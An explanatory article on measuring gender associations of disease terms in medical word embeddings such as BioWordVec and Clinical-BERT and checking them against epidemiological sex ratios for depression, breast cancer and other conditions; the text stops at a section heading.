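# Accurate and conflicting gender bias in medical word embeddings: checking learned associations against clinical evidence

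## What is an accurate or a conflicting bias in a medical word embedding?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word in a language-processing program. Software learns these numbers from large amounts of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. In embeddings built from hospital notes and medical abstracts, many disease names are slightly closer to words for women, such as "she" and "mother", or to words for men. This difference is the disease term's gender association. For some diseases, but not all, the association agrees with what epidemiologists know about who gets the disease.

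Depression is an example of a conflicting bias. Doctors diagnose it more often in women than in men, but *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction* (Sogancioglu and Kaya, 2022) found that words for depression lean slightly towards the male side in two embeddings with medical training text. The same words lean slightly towards the female side in two embeddings trained on news, Wikipedia and books, so, oddly, only the general embeddings match the difference in diagnosis.

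Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues (2021), in *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories*, had already found that the single word "depression" was associated more with men than with women in the same two medical embeddings. They proposed calling a gender association an accurate bias if it points to the sex in which the disease is more common, and a conflicting bias if the medical evidence does not support it.

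### How text becomes a vector

Linguists observed in the 1950s that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, and embeddings rely on this. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain how the program word2vec uses this observation to represent words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. It starts by giving every word in the vocabulary a random vector, then works through the text a few words at a time. Where "jam" appears within a couple of words of "apricot", the program moves their vectors closer together. It also moves "apricot" away from a few words drawn at random, such as "Tolstoy". Each word actually has two vectors, one for its role as the word in focus and one for its role as a neighbour, so two words with similar neighbours end up close together even if they seldom appear side by side.

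A word embedding learns from text, without being told what a disease is or who gets it. If "she" and "migraine" often appear in the same kinds of sentence, training moves their vectors closer together. This closeness is the gender association, and it reflects how people write about migraine rather than a count of patients who have it.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors $v$ and $w$ of $N$ numbers each,

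$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction is large when both vectors have large values in the same positions. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths, which would otherwise give frequent words higher scores. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for those that point in opposite directions.

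Jurafsky and Martin give an example that represents three words by how often each occurs near "pie", "data" and "computer". The counts are (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". The cosine of "digital" and "information" is 0.996, and that of "cherry" and "information" is 0.018. In a trained medical embedding, related terms such as "atherosclerosis" and "angina" score around 0.6. Gender associations are much weaker. The mental disorders that Sogancioglu and colleagues tested average less than 0.1 when measured against a line that runs between male and female words.

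Word2vec, GloVe and fastText produce static embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. GloVe learns its vectors from counts of how often words occur together across a whole body of text. FastText builds a word's vector from the vectors of its letter sequences, so it handles rare terms better. Static embeddings have a drawback when a word has several senses. In a hospital note, "depression" can mean a mood disorder, slowed breathing or a dip in a heart trace, and a static embedding combines all three in one vector.

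Contextual embeddings avoid this by computing a word's vector from the sentence around it. BERT, a neural network from 2018 that learned partly by filling in blanks in sentences, works this way. It has no single vector for "depression", so a researcher who wants to measure the word's gender association must first choose a sentence to put it in.

### The medical texts and the models

Most of the medical embeddings that researchers have checked for gender associations come from two bodies of text. One is MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a single Boston hospital. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) report in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* that it covers 38,597 adult patients between 2001 and 2012. Of these patients, 55.9% were male, and the median age was 65.8. Diseases of the heart and circulation were the main diagnosis in over a third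 of stays. The text consists of progress notes, discharge summaries and reports on scans and heart traces. The database's makers removed patients' names but kept the pronouns, and "he" and "she" appear throughout because staff write about patients in the third person. The embeddings discussed here predate the database's much larger successor, MIMIC-IV.

The other is PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical research. Developers usually take titles and abstracts from it. An abstract tends to describe groups ("women over 50", "male rats"), while a ward note describes one person.

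BioWordVec is the main static model. In *BioWordVec, improving biomedical word embeddings with subword information and MeSH*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) built it with fastText from 27.6 million PubMed records and sequences of terms from the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH). It represents each word as 200 numbers. A later release adds the MIMIC-III notes, but they make up a small part of the training text. In *BioSentVec*, a related project that represents whole sentences, Chen, Peng and Lu (2018) counted about 4.35 billion words and punctuation marks in PubMed and 539 million in MIMIC-III, a ratio of roughly eight to one.

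The proportion matters because the two gender studies describe BioWordVec differently. Sogancioglu and Kaya describe it as a PubMed embedding, while Sogancioglu and colleagues say it was trained on the MIMIC-III notes. If both studies used the combined release, any gender bias in BioWordVec probably comes more from research abstracts than from clinical notes.

Clinical-BERT is the contextual counterpart. In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) took a BERT model already trained on Wikipedia and books and continued its training on about 2 million MIMIC-III notes. Its associations therefore come from both general English and hospital language. They also released versions that start from BioBERT, a BERT model with extra training on PubMed. Alsentzer and colleagues list as a limitation that the notes come from one hospital's intensive-care unit,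 since care differs considerably between institutions. For comparison with these medical models, Sogancioglu and Kaya used the original BERT and a word2vec embedding trained on Google News.

### Rates of disease in women and men

The other half of the comparison comes from epidemiology. Prevalence is the share of people who have a disease in a given period, and incidence is the rate at which new cases arise. The sex ratio is the rate in one sex divided by the rate in the other, so a female-to-male ratio of 2 means the disease is twice as common in women.

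It makes a difference which rate goes into the ratio. Suppose that each year a disease strikes 10 in every 1,000 women and 10 in every 1,000 men, and that it lasts four years in women and two in men. By incidence the sex ratio is 1. By prevalence it is about 2, because at any moment some 40 women and 20 men per 1,000 are ill. A female lean for that disease would be accurate on one figure and conflicting on the other. (Many published figures also count diagnoses, which can differ from the number of people who are actually ill.)

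*Sex and gender differences and biases in artificial intelligence for biomedicine* (Cirillo, Catuara-Solarz and colleagues, 2020) uses "sex" for biological aspects and "gender" for socio-cultural ones. An embedding's gender associations come only from gendered language, whereas epidemiologists mostly sort patients by recorded sex, so checking the associations against epidemiological data treats sex and gender as equivalent. The embedding studies also use lists of binary word pairs, such as "she" and "he", so their results don't cover intersex, transgender or nonbinary patients. Cirillo and colleagues note that clinical studies of these patients are scarce too.

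### The definitions and the case they leave out

Sogancioglu and colleagues call a bias accurate when the disease's vector is more similar to one gender and the medical literature reports a higher rate of the disease in that gender. Their example is breast cancer. They cite US forecasts for 2021 of around 280,000 cases in women and 2,000 in men, so an embedding should place "breast cancer" nearer the female words. A bias is conflicting when the vector is more similar to one gender but no statistics show that the disease is more common in that gender. To tell the two apart, they suggest consulting statistics or medical experts.

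They claim that accurate biases help later programs classify symptoms as a disease and that conflicting biases hinder them. The claim has some merit, because a patient's sex is evidence about some diagnoses, but they don't test it and leave that to future work. Either half of the claim could also be wrong. For example, a program that relies heavily on an accurate association might overlook the occasional man with breast cancer.

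Crossing what the literature reports with what the embedding shows gives nine combinations.

| Medical literature | Embedding leans female | Embedding leans male | Embedding leans neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common in women | Accurate | Conflicting | No name |
| More common in men | Conflicting | Accurate | No name |
| No difference | Conflicting | Conflicting | No bias, and none expected |

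The gap in the definitions is in the right-hand column. When a disease is more common in one sex but the embedding shows no gender bias, there is nothing to classify as accurate or conflicting, so the definitions don't register that the embedding has missed a real difference. Removing all gender information from an embedding would therefore eliminate its conflicting biases, and the embedding would look ideal if judged only by its number of conflicts. But if accurate associations help prediction, it would have lost useful information.

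The definitions are also incomplete. They set no threshold for "neither way", and a cosine is almost never exactly zero, so a researcher who uses only the sign will put even the tiniest lean in one of the first two columns. They also don't account for size, so a faint female lean for breast cancer counts as accurate just as a strong one does. And because a conflicting bias is a lean without supporting statistics, they put a disease that nobody has studied by sex in the same category as diseases for which good studies found no difference.

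Sogancioglu and colleagues also apply the terms in two ways. When they introduce the terms, they call a female lean for mental illnesses conflicting, because women's more frequent diagnoses seem to reflect social and statistical bias. In their results, they call a male lean for depression conflicting, because women are more likely to have it. Both judgments could be right only if the true rates were equal, but their results table lists depression as more common in women. Only the second usage follows from the definitions as written.

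### Veridical associations, and what "bias" means

Researchers checked embeddings against official figures before the idea was applied to medicine. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) showed in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in *Science* in 2017, that a GloVe embedding built from web pages reproduces many associations that psychologists have measured in people. Some are harmless, such as a preference for flowers over insects, and some are prejudices about race or gender. The researchers called others veridical, meaning true to the facts.

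Their main example of an accurate bias was occupations. They scored each of 50 job titles by subtracting its average cosine similarity to eight male words from its average cosine similarity to eight female words, then dividing by the spread of all these similarities. They compared the scores with the percentage of women in each job in 2015 US labour statistics and found a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. In a similar test of first names used by both sexes, the correlation with 1990 census data was 0.84.

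Later work found the same kind of link, with varying strength. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.57 for 62 occupations in the United Kingdom. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), the association follows both the direction and the size of an occupation's gender gap. The fitted lines pass close to the origin, so an occupation with equal numbers of men and women scores near zero.

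The position of zero matters more for diseases than it did for jobs, because each disease term is labelled "accurate" or "conflicting" according to which side of zero its score falls on. A correlation describes a whole list of words, and it would not change if every score moved by the same amount towards the male side. If all disease terms in an embedding sat slightly too far towards "he", perhaps because more of the patients were men, the ranking of diseases could be excellent while many of the individual labels were wrong.

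The medical studies also take their use of the word "bias" from Caliskan and colleagues. In machine learning, it can mean any prior information that tilts a system, and Caliskan and colleagues reserve "prejudice" for the harmful kind. In this sense, a bias in an embedding is a measured lean, such as the female lean of "breast cancer", which nobody would call a fault. Even an association that matches the facts describes only the world as it is. Labour statistics, for example, show who holds a job today, which may reflect discrimination that kept others out.

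Cirillo and colleagues instead divide biases into desirable and undesirable according to their effect on patients' wellbeing and access to care, and they count claims based on skewed evidence as undesirable. For example, they suggest that the higher reported rates of depression in women may come partly from questionnaire items about symptoms that are more common in women. A bias associating "depression" with women could then be accurate, because it matches the published rates, but still undesirable.

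## How is the gender association of a disease term measured?

Judging whether a disease term's gender association is accurate or conflicting requires a measure of both its direction and its size. Direct Bias, which both Sogancioglu studies use, gives only the size. Other measures give the direction, but some compare lists of words and reveal little about a single disease. In this section, a positive number always means a lean towards female words.

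### The gender direction

The simplest way to find gender in an embedding is to subtract the vector of "he" from the vector of "she". The result points from the male word to the female one. A single pair is unreliable because words have other uses. "Man", for example, can be an exclamation or a verb. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) therefore combined ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John".

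They did so with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. If $d_i$ is the female vector minus the male vector for pair $i$, the first principal component is

$$g=\arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{10}(v\cdot d_i)^2$$

Here $v\cdot d_i$ is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. Its magnitude is large when $v$ lies along the difference. In the Google News embedding, one direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, and Bolukbasi and colleagues took it as the gender direction. Sogancioglu and Kaya also found a dominant direction in their four embeddings, but it stood out less in the medical embeddings than in the general ones.

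The formula squares each dot product, so $v$ and $-v$ do equally well and the sign of $g$ is arbitrary. The software may return a $g$ that points towards "she" on one run and "he" on another. A researcher who doesn't check the sign could get every verdict backwards. To fix it, the researcher can compare $g$ with the ten differences and multiply it by −1 if it points against them. Checking only one word isn't safe. In the Google News embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that even "male" fell on the female side, though less far than "female", perhaps because of phrases such as "male nurse".

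The input to the analysis also matters. Standard software first subtracts the average of its inputs. The average of ten she-minus-he differences is roughly the gender direction, so subtracting it would largely remove that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided this by centring each pair on its own midpoint. Sogancioglu and colleagues report using the vectors of the gender words as input and mention no subtraction. If they did exactly that, their main component could partly reflect another contrast, such as pronouns against family words.

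Even when calculated correctly, the principal component can be a poor gender direction. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proves this with two word pairs in two dimensions, whose differences are (1, 2) and (1, −2). The pairs agree on the first axis and disagree on the second. The sum of squares is 2 along the first axis and 8 along the second, so the principal component is the second axis. A word on that axis gets the highest possible bias score even though it is, on average, equally close to both genders.

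### Direct Bias and the signed cosine

Bolukbasi and colleagues defined Direct Bias for a set $N$ of words that ought to be neutral:

$$\text{DirectBias}(N)=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}\left|\cos(w,g)\right|$$

The full version of the measure raises each term to a power, usually 1, that sets how strict the measure is. For 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, the result was 0.08.

The bars in the formula remove the minus signs. This suits the original purpose, because otherwise a female lean for "nurse" would cancel a male lean for "architect" and the embedding would look neutral. But comparing a disease term with clinical evidence requires the sign, because it shows which gender the term leans toward. A score of 0.09 for "depression" could be accurate or conflicting, and only the signed cosine, $\cos(w,g)$ without the bars, shows which.

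Both medical studies work around this, but neither does so very clearly. Sogancioglu and Kaya label each Direct Bias score M or F but don't explain how to choose the letter when a score covers a list of synonyms. Sogancioglu and colleagues report a Direct Bias score of −0.11 for "depression" in Clinical-BERT. Direct Bias is an absolute value and can't be negative, so the figure must be a signed cosine.

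Even vectors that point in random directions have an average Direct Bias above zero. In $d$ dimensions, their average absolute cosine with any fixed line is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which is 0.056 for BioWordVec's 200 dimensions and 0.029 for Clinical-BERT's 768. These figures are only a guide, because real vectors don't spread evenly in all directions. But they are not far from the category averages that Sogancioglu and colleagues report, which are 0.04 to 0.08 for BioWordVec and 0.03 to 0.04 for Clinical-BERT. Some of the gap between the two models may therefore come from their different numbers of dimensions.

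### A worked example

Take four invented vectors of three numbers each.

| Word | Vector | Length |
|---|---|---|
| she | (5, 3, 5) | 7.68 |
| he | (1, 7, 3) | 7.68 |
| migraine | (2, 2, 1) | 3 |
| gout | (2, 2, −1) | 3 |

Subtracting "he" from "she" gives (4, −4, 2), which has length 6. Dividing by 6 gives the gender direction, $g=(\tfrac23,-\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$. Principal component analysis is unnecessary with only one pair, and the order of subtraction fixes the sign of $g$.

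For "migraine", the dot product with $g$ is $(4-4+1)/3=\tfrac13$. Dividing by the word's length of 3 gives a signed cosine of $\tfrac19$, or 0.11. For "gout", the dot product is $(4-4-1)/3=-\tfrac13$ and the signed cosine is −0.11. The Direct Bias of the two words is the average of the absolute values of their cosines, which is 0.11.

Suppose the clinical literature finds migraine more common in women and gout more common in men, so that both associations are accurate. If the two diseases swapped vectors, both associations would conflict with the literature, but the Direct Bias would still be 0.11. The mean of the signed cosines would also be zero in both cases. The only safe course is to report a signed cosine for each disease.

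### WEAT

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) set out the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the *Science* paper on occupations and names. It does without a principal component. For a word $w$, a set $F$ of female words and a set $M$ of male words, the association is

$$s(w)=\operatorname*{mean}_{f\in F}\cos(w,f)-\operatorname*{mean}_{m\in M}\cos(w,m)$$

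In the worked example, "migraine" has a cosine of 0.91 with "she" and 0.82 with "he", so $s$ is about 0.09. For "gout" it is about −0.09. The sign doesn't have to be set by hand. Schröder and colleagues show that $s$ equals the cosine between $w$ and the line from the average male word to the average female word, multiplied by the length of that line. The length is 0.78 in the example, but it differs between embeddings, so a score of 0.09 in BioWordVec doesn't represent the same strength of association as 0.09 in word2vec.

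This score suits a single disease, but it isn't the figure that most WEAT studies report. The full test takes two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and computes an effect size:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The effect size lies between −2 and 2. To get a p-value, the test regroups the words into two new sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger.

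Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, prove that with one word in each set, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the underlying difference. "Migraine" against "gout" gives 0.174 divided by 0.087, which is 2. Scores of −0.010 and −0.011 would also give 2, even though both diseases would then lean male. The p-value doesn't help either, because two words can be arranged in only two ways, so it can only be 0 or 0.5.

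With longer lists, the WEAT effect size measures how well two groups of diseases separate by gender association. It can be large even when each disease's association is tiny, provided that the associations are consistent within each group. So WEAT could show that a list of diseases more common in women lies nearer to female words than a list of diseases more common in men, but not that any one disease has an accurate association.

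### RIPA

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA) as a replacement. It is the dot product of the word's vector with the gender direction:

$$\beta(w)=w\cdot g=\|w\|\cos(w,g)$$

For "migraine" in the worked example it is 0.33, and for "gout" −0.33. RIPA and the signed cosine always agree on the sign if they use the same gender direction, so they give the same verdict. The difference is that RIPA keeps the length of the vector. For word2vec and GloVe this gives the score a meaning. If the direction comes from one pair and the vectors reproduce the statistics of the training text perfectly, then for word2vec

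$$\beta(w)=k\,\log\frac{p(w\mid\text{she})}{p(w\mid\text{he})}$$

where $p(w\mid\text{she})$ is the chance that a word found near "she" is $w$, and $k$ is a positive constant for that pair. A score above zero then means that the disease makes up a larger share of the words around "she" than of the words around "he".

Trained vectors don't reproduce the gender associations in their source text perfectly. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared each word's RIPA score in a word2vec embedding of Wikipedia with the score computed from the text alone. For 200 randomly chosen words, the average size of the score hardly changed, from 0.125 in the text to 0.119 in the embedding. But stereotyped words became much more gendered, with "nurse" going from 0.19 to 1.05 on the female side. The researchers think this happens because training also pulls together words that share neighbours. They didn't test disease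 names, so it is unclear which pattern these follow. One of the random words, "hormonal", went from 0.33 to 0.55, also on the female side.

RIPA has no significance test. Judging whether a gender association is more than noise requires knowing how often the disease term occurs near the gender words, and those counts are in the training text, not the embedding. This is a serious gap for rare diseases. The score can also change with the choice of gender words, so *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) computes it for every female and male pair and reports the minimum, median and maximum.

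*Quantifying 60 Years of Gender Bias in Biomedical Research with Word Embeddings* (Rios, Joshi and Shin, 2020) uses RIPA for individual words in PubMed embeddings because its other two measures, WEAT and the Embedding Coherence Test, work only on sets of words. The Embedding Coherence Test ranks a list of words by closeness to the average of the male words and again by closeness to the average of the female words, then correlates the two rankings. The result shows how gendered the list is, but not whether any word in it leans male or female.

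### Filling in a blank

A masked model such as BERT learned by predicting hidden words, so a researcher can question it directly instead of measuring angles. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, start from a template, for example "she has depression". They hide the pronoun and read off the probability that the model gives to "she". Then they hide the disease as well and read off the probability of "she" again. The second figure shows how likely "she" is in a sentence of that shape when the model has no information about the disease. The association is

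$$a(\text{she})=\log\frac{P(\text{she}\mid\text{disease shown})}{P(\text{she}\mid\text{disease hidden})}$$

The log-probability score is $a(\text{she})-a(\text{he})$.

Suppose the model assigns "she" a probability of 0.30 and "he" 0.40 when the sentence contains "depression", and 0.20 and 0.50 when the disease is hidden. Then $a(\text{she})$ is $\log 1.5$, or 0.41, and $a(\text{he})$ is $\log 0.8$, or −0.22. The score is the difference, 0.63, which is a female lean even though "he" is still more likely. The score measures how far the disease shifts the model from its default, which is useful if the default leans male for reasons unrelated to the disease.

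The log-probability score gives the direction of gender association for a single disease. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) notes that it can't be applied to static embeddings, because they don't predict missing words. For BERT, it seems more sensitive than cosines. Kurita and colleagues tested the score and WEAT, which uses cosines, on five associations known from psychology, such as men with careers and women with family. WEAT found none of them statistically significant in BERT, while the log-probability score found all five. This is a reason to be cautious about the cosines that both Sogancioglu studies take from BERT models.

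Subtracting the default doesn't guarantee that a score of zero is neutral, however. In the same paper, 80.0% of positive character traits and 78.9% of negative ones leaned male in BERT. If most terms still lean male after the correction, a slight male lean for a disease is weak evidence of an association specific to that disease. A score near zero is also ambiguous, because the model may not have learned the term. *AmchiBias* (2026), a test of stereotypes about Goan identity groups, addresses a similar problem by separately checking whether each model can distinguish meaningful sentences from meaningless ones.

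Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, adapted the score to hospital notes. They wrote templates in clinicians' shorthand, such as "this is a 45 yo [GEND] with a pmh of diabetes", where "pmh" means past medical history and the bracket holds the gender word. They varied the wording to produce between 256 and 18,000 templates per topic, then used a statistical test to compare the male and female scores across them. They warn that a statistically significant difference is not necessarily an unintended bias.

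### Terms of several words

Many disease names are longer than one word, and BioWordVec has vectors only for single words. Sogancioglu and colleagues therefore average the vectors of the parts. For "breast cancer", with vectors $b$ and $c$, the signed cosine becomes

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{b+c}{2},\,g\right)=\frac{b\cdot g+c\cdot g}{\|b+c\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the two words' RIPA scores, so a longer vector can count for more. "Cancer" contributes the same amount to "breast cancer" as to "prostate cancer", so any difference in which gender the two names lean toward must come from "breast" and "prostate". Those words also appear in text unrelated to cancer. An embedding could therefore be judged accurate on breast cancer because "breast" leans female, even if it encodes nothing about who gets the disease.

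The alternatives also lose information. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues replaced long job titles with broader single words, so "chemical engineer" became "engineer"; the same rule would reduce "breast cancer" to "cancer". Rios and colleagues split the names of mental disorders into separate words and scored each one. "Specific learning disorder, with impairment in mathematics" yielded "mathematics", which ranked among the ten most male-leaning disorder words of the 1980s and 1990s, but that result describes the word rather than the disorder. The Google News embedding avoids the problem for common phrases, such as "ovarian cancer", by giving each its own vector.

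With Clinical-BERT, the researcher must also choose the sentence around the term. For mental disorders, Sogancioglu and colleagues used a sentence that starts with the term and says it is a mental health disorder in the list of ICD-9-CM codes, the diagnosis codes that US hospitals used for billing. The sentence contains no gendered word, but it isn't entirely neutral, since few clinicians would write it in a note. Sogancioglu and Kaya used "X is a synonym of depression" for a list that includes "anxiety" and "falling asleep", so the score for "falling asleep" partly reflects the word "depression".

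Long names also complicate the masked scores, because BERT splits rare words into pieces. Given the start of "schizophrenia", a model can easily predict the end, which makes the whole word look more probable than it should. *AmchiBias* scores whole sentences by hiding one piece at a time, using a 2023 variant that also hides every later piece of the same word.

### Why a cosine is not a sex ratio

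A disease that is 10% more common in women has a sex ratio of 1.1. A cosine of 0.10, however, means that the word's vector makes an angle of about 84 degrees with the gender direction, and only 1% of its squared length lies along that direction. Equal rates correspond to a sex ratio of 1 and, ideally, to a cosine of 0. A cosine can't exceed 1, but a sex ratio has no upper limit, and the breast cancer forecasts that Sogancioglu and colleagues cite imply a ratio of about 140 to 1. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues concede that similarities between word vectors "notoriously lack any intuitive interpretation".

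To turn cosines into ratios, a researcher would have to fit a line through diseases whose ratios are already known. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* does this for occupations, fitting the association against the logarithm of the proportion of women in each job. Such a line holds only for the embedding and gender words that produced it. The fit can also be loose. In *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, the correlation for UK occupations leaves most of the variation in the real gender shares unexplained. Neither of the Sogancioglu studies fits a line for diseases, so their scores can be checked against clinical ratios for direction but not for size.

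RIPA is the measure most similar in form to a sex ratio. The ratio inside its logarithm compares mentions of a disease per mention of "she" with mentions per mention of "he", just as a sex ratio compares cases per woman with cases per man. But RIPA counts words rather than patients, and one patient with a long stay in intensive care can account for dozens of notes.

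## What does the clinical literature say about sex differences in the test diseases?

Researchers have checked medical embeddings mainly against seven conditions: breast cancer, depression, anxiety disorders, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), bipolar disorder, schizophrenia and antisocial personality disorder. Only breast cancer has a sex ratio so large that its direction is beyond dispute. Depression and anxiety disorders are about one and a half times as common in women as in men. Bipolar disorder and schizophrenia occur at such similar rates in both sexes that whether an embedding is judged to match the clinical evidence can depend on which source a researcher picks. Every ratio in this section is female to male.

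### Registries, surveys and medical records

Pathologists confirm breast cancer by examining tissue, and cancer registries count the confirmed cases in a region. Mental disorders have no such physical test, so epidemiologists count them in other ways. They can count the diagnoses in medical records or insurance claims, which gives the diagnosed prevalence. Or they can interview a random sample of the population about the symptoms in the official criteria. These surveys are meant to estimate the underlying prevalence, which is the share of people who have the condition, diagnosed or not.

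Records and surveys give the same sex ratio only if an ill woman and an ill man are equally likely to get a diagnosis. Let $c_F$ be the share of ill women who have a diagnosis on record, and $c_M$ the share of ill men. Leaving aside people who have the diagnosis but not the illness,

$$\text{diagnosed ratio}=\text{underlying ratio}\times\frac{c_F}{c_M}$$

If depression were equally common in both sexes, but 60% of depressed women and 40% of depressed men had a diagnosis, the records would show a female-to-male ratio of 1.5.

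The two shares probably differ. Sogancioglu and colleagues point out that ideas about manliness discourage some men from seeking care, while limits on women's movement, schooling and decision-making keep some women from it. They also cite the view that men and women cope with similar problems differently, so a woman may be diagnosed with depression and a man with alcohol abuse. Many ill people never reach a doctor. According to the World Health Organization's *World mental health today* (2025), only 9% of people with major depression get even minimally adequate treatment. Patient records in much of the world may therefore cover a small and unrepresentative share of ill people.

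Surveys can count cases without relying on a doctor's diagnosis, but they depend on people admitting to their symptoms, and WHO warns that culture affects how ready people are to do so. Interviewers also ask only about the symptoms on their list.

The newest worldwide figures for mental disorders come from *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (2026), by collaborators in the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, an international project that estimates how common hundreds of diseases are. They gathered about 2,000 sources on prevalence. They adjusted results from surveys that used a different definition or interviewers without clinical training, calculating the correction from matched pairs of surveys. A statistical model then estimated rates for each sex, age group and country, drawing on data from the surrounding region where a country had little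 of its own.

Most of these sources had to represent the general population, but for schizophrenia the collaborators also accepted samples of hospital patients and outpatients, and for bipolar disorder they used US insurance claims. The ratios for these two disorders therefore mix underlying prevalence with diagnosed prevalence.

The table shows the GBD estimates for 2023, with 95% uncertainty intervals in brackets. The rates are cases per 100,000 people, adjusted to a common age structure.

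| Condition | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorders | 7,039 (5,476–8,955) | 4,418 (3,361–5,794) | 1.59 |
| Major depressive disorder | 3,432 (2,841–4,196) | 2,200 (1,783–2,761) | 1.56 |
| Bipolar disorder | 437 (372–521) | 406 (345–485) | 1.08 |
| Schizophrenia | 295 (247–349) | 329 (276–388) | 0.90 |
| Personality disorders with no other mental or substance use disorder | 1,192 (942–1,505) | 1,772 (1,394–2,207) | 0.67 |

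The women's and men's intervals overlap in every row except depression. This doesn't mean the rates could easily be equal, because much of the uncertainty is about how common a disorder is overall, and an error in that estimate moves both rates in the same direction. The interval around the difference between the sexes is more useful. The GBD collaborators report it for disease burden, which is roughly prevalence multiplied by severity, and it excludes zero for all these conditions.

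### Breast cancer

Sogancioglu and colleagues imply a ratio of about 140, based on US forecasts of new cases in 2021. The forecast for men was around 2,000. If that number is accurate only to the nearest thousand, the ratio could be from about 110 to 190.

The worldwide figure is lower, with women making up 98.97% of people with breast cancer in GBD estimates for 2019, or about 96 women for every man. Santomà, Jambrina and colleagues (2024) used these estimates in *Sex bias in prospective follow-up observational studies with drugs* to compare the sex of participants in drug studies with that of patients worldwide. The GBD estimates cover people who already have the disease, while the US forecasts cover new cases, so the two figures needn't match.

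Differences in help-seeking or doctors' habits could not reverse the sex difference in breast cancer. Even if doctors found every case in women and missed half of those in men, a recorded ratio of 140 women to one man would mean a true ratio of 70 to one.

### Depression

The GBD ratio of 1.56 is for major depressive disorder. WHO reports that 6.9% of women and 4.6% of men aged 20 or over had a depressive disorder in 2021, a ratio of 1.5. Its figures use the previous GBD edition and include dysthymia, a milder and longer-lasting form of depression. In the 2019 estimates that Santomà and colleagues used, women made up 62.3% of people with major depression, or about 1.65 women per man. These figures all come from one project, so they don't independently confirm each other, but they show how much the ratio changes with the edition and the definition.

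Pooling national surveys directly gives a larger difference. Across nationally representative samples with 1.7 million people in all, a woman's odds of major depression are 1.95 times a man's, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.88 to 2.03. Odds are the number of people with the condition divided by the number without it, so an odds ratio is not quite a sex ratio. If $p$ is the prevalence in men, the conversion is

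$$\text{sex ratio}=\frac{\text{odds ratio}}{1-p+p\times\text{odds ratio}}$$

With WHO's figure of 4.6% for men, an odds ratio of 1.95 converts to a sex ratio of 1.87, so the conversion explains only a little of the difference from the GBD figure.

The period the interviewer asks about may explain more. *Gender Differences in Depression*, a review of genetic evidence, puts the ratio above 1.7 for depression at any time in life and at 1.4 for the past 12 months. It also reports that depression seems to last and recur equally in both sexes. If that were exactly right, the two ratios should be about the same, because the same share of women and men who had ever been depressed would have been ill in the past year. Perhaps men are more likely to forget old episodes or play them down. The GBD collaborators prefer surveys that ask about the past 12 months or less because memory is unreliable.

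Age makes a larger difference. In the pooled surveys, the odds ratio is 2.37 at age 12 and rises to 3.02 at ages 13 to 15, then falls and stays fairly stable through adulthood. Among people aged 70 and over, WHO reports depressive disorders in 6.7% of women and 4.9% of men, a ratio of about 1.4. For an embedding trained on MIMIC-III's intensive-care notes, this older-age ratio is a better comparison than the teenage figure, since half the adult patients in that dataset were over 65.

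The sex difference in depression also varies by country. In the 2002 World Health Survey, the odds ratio was 0.83 in Sri Lanka, 1.30 in India and 7.04 in Vietnam. Some of this variation is noise, because a single survey can contain few cases. Among Canadians aged 80 and over, one national survey gave an odds ratio of 0.22 in 2002 and another gave 5.07 in 2012, an implausibly large change for ten years. But some of the variation follows a pattern. The sex difference in diagnosable depression is larger in countries with greater gender equality, although the difference in scores on symptom questionnaires shows no such trend. A researcher who checks an embedding against one country's survey could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on the country.

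The difference in questionnaire scores is also modest, with the average woman scoring 0.27 standard deviations higher than the average man. If the scores follow a bell curve in both sexes, a randomly chosen woman would have more symptoms than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time.

The difference also appears in people whose symptoms fall short of a diagnosis. *The prevalence and risk of developing major depression* gives a pooled prevalence of subthreshold depression of 13.8% in women and 9.68% in men, a ratio of 1.4. Doctors' habits can't easily account for this, since these people don't meet the criteria for the disorder. It is still unclear whether the criteria suit men.

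### Counting anger and alcohol as symptoms

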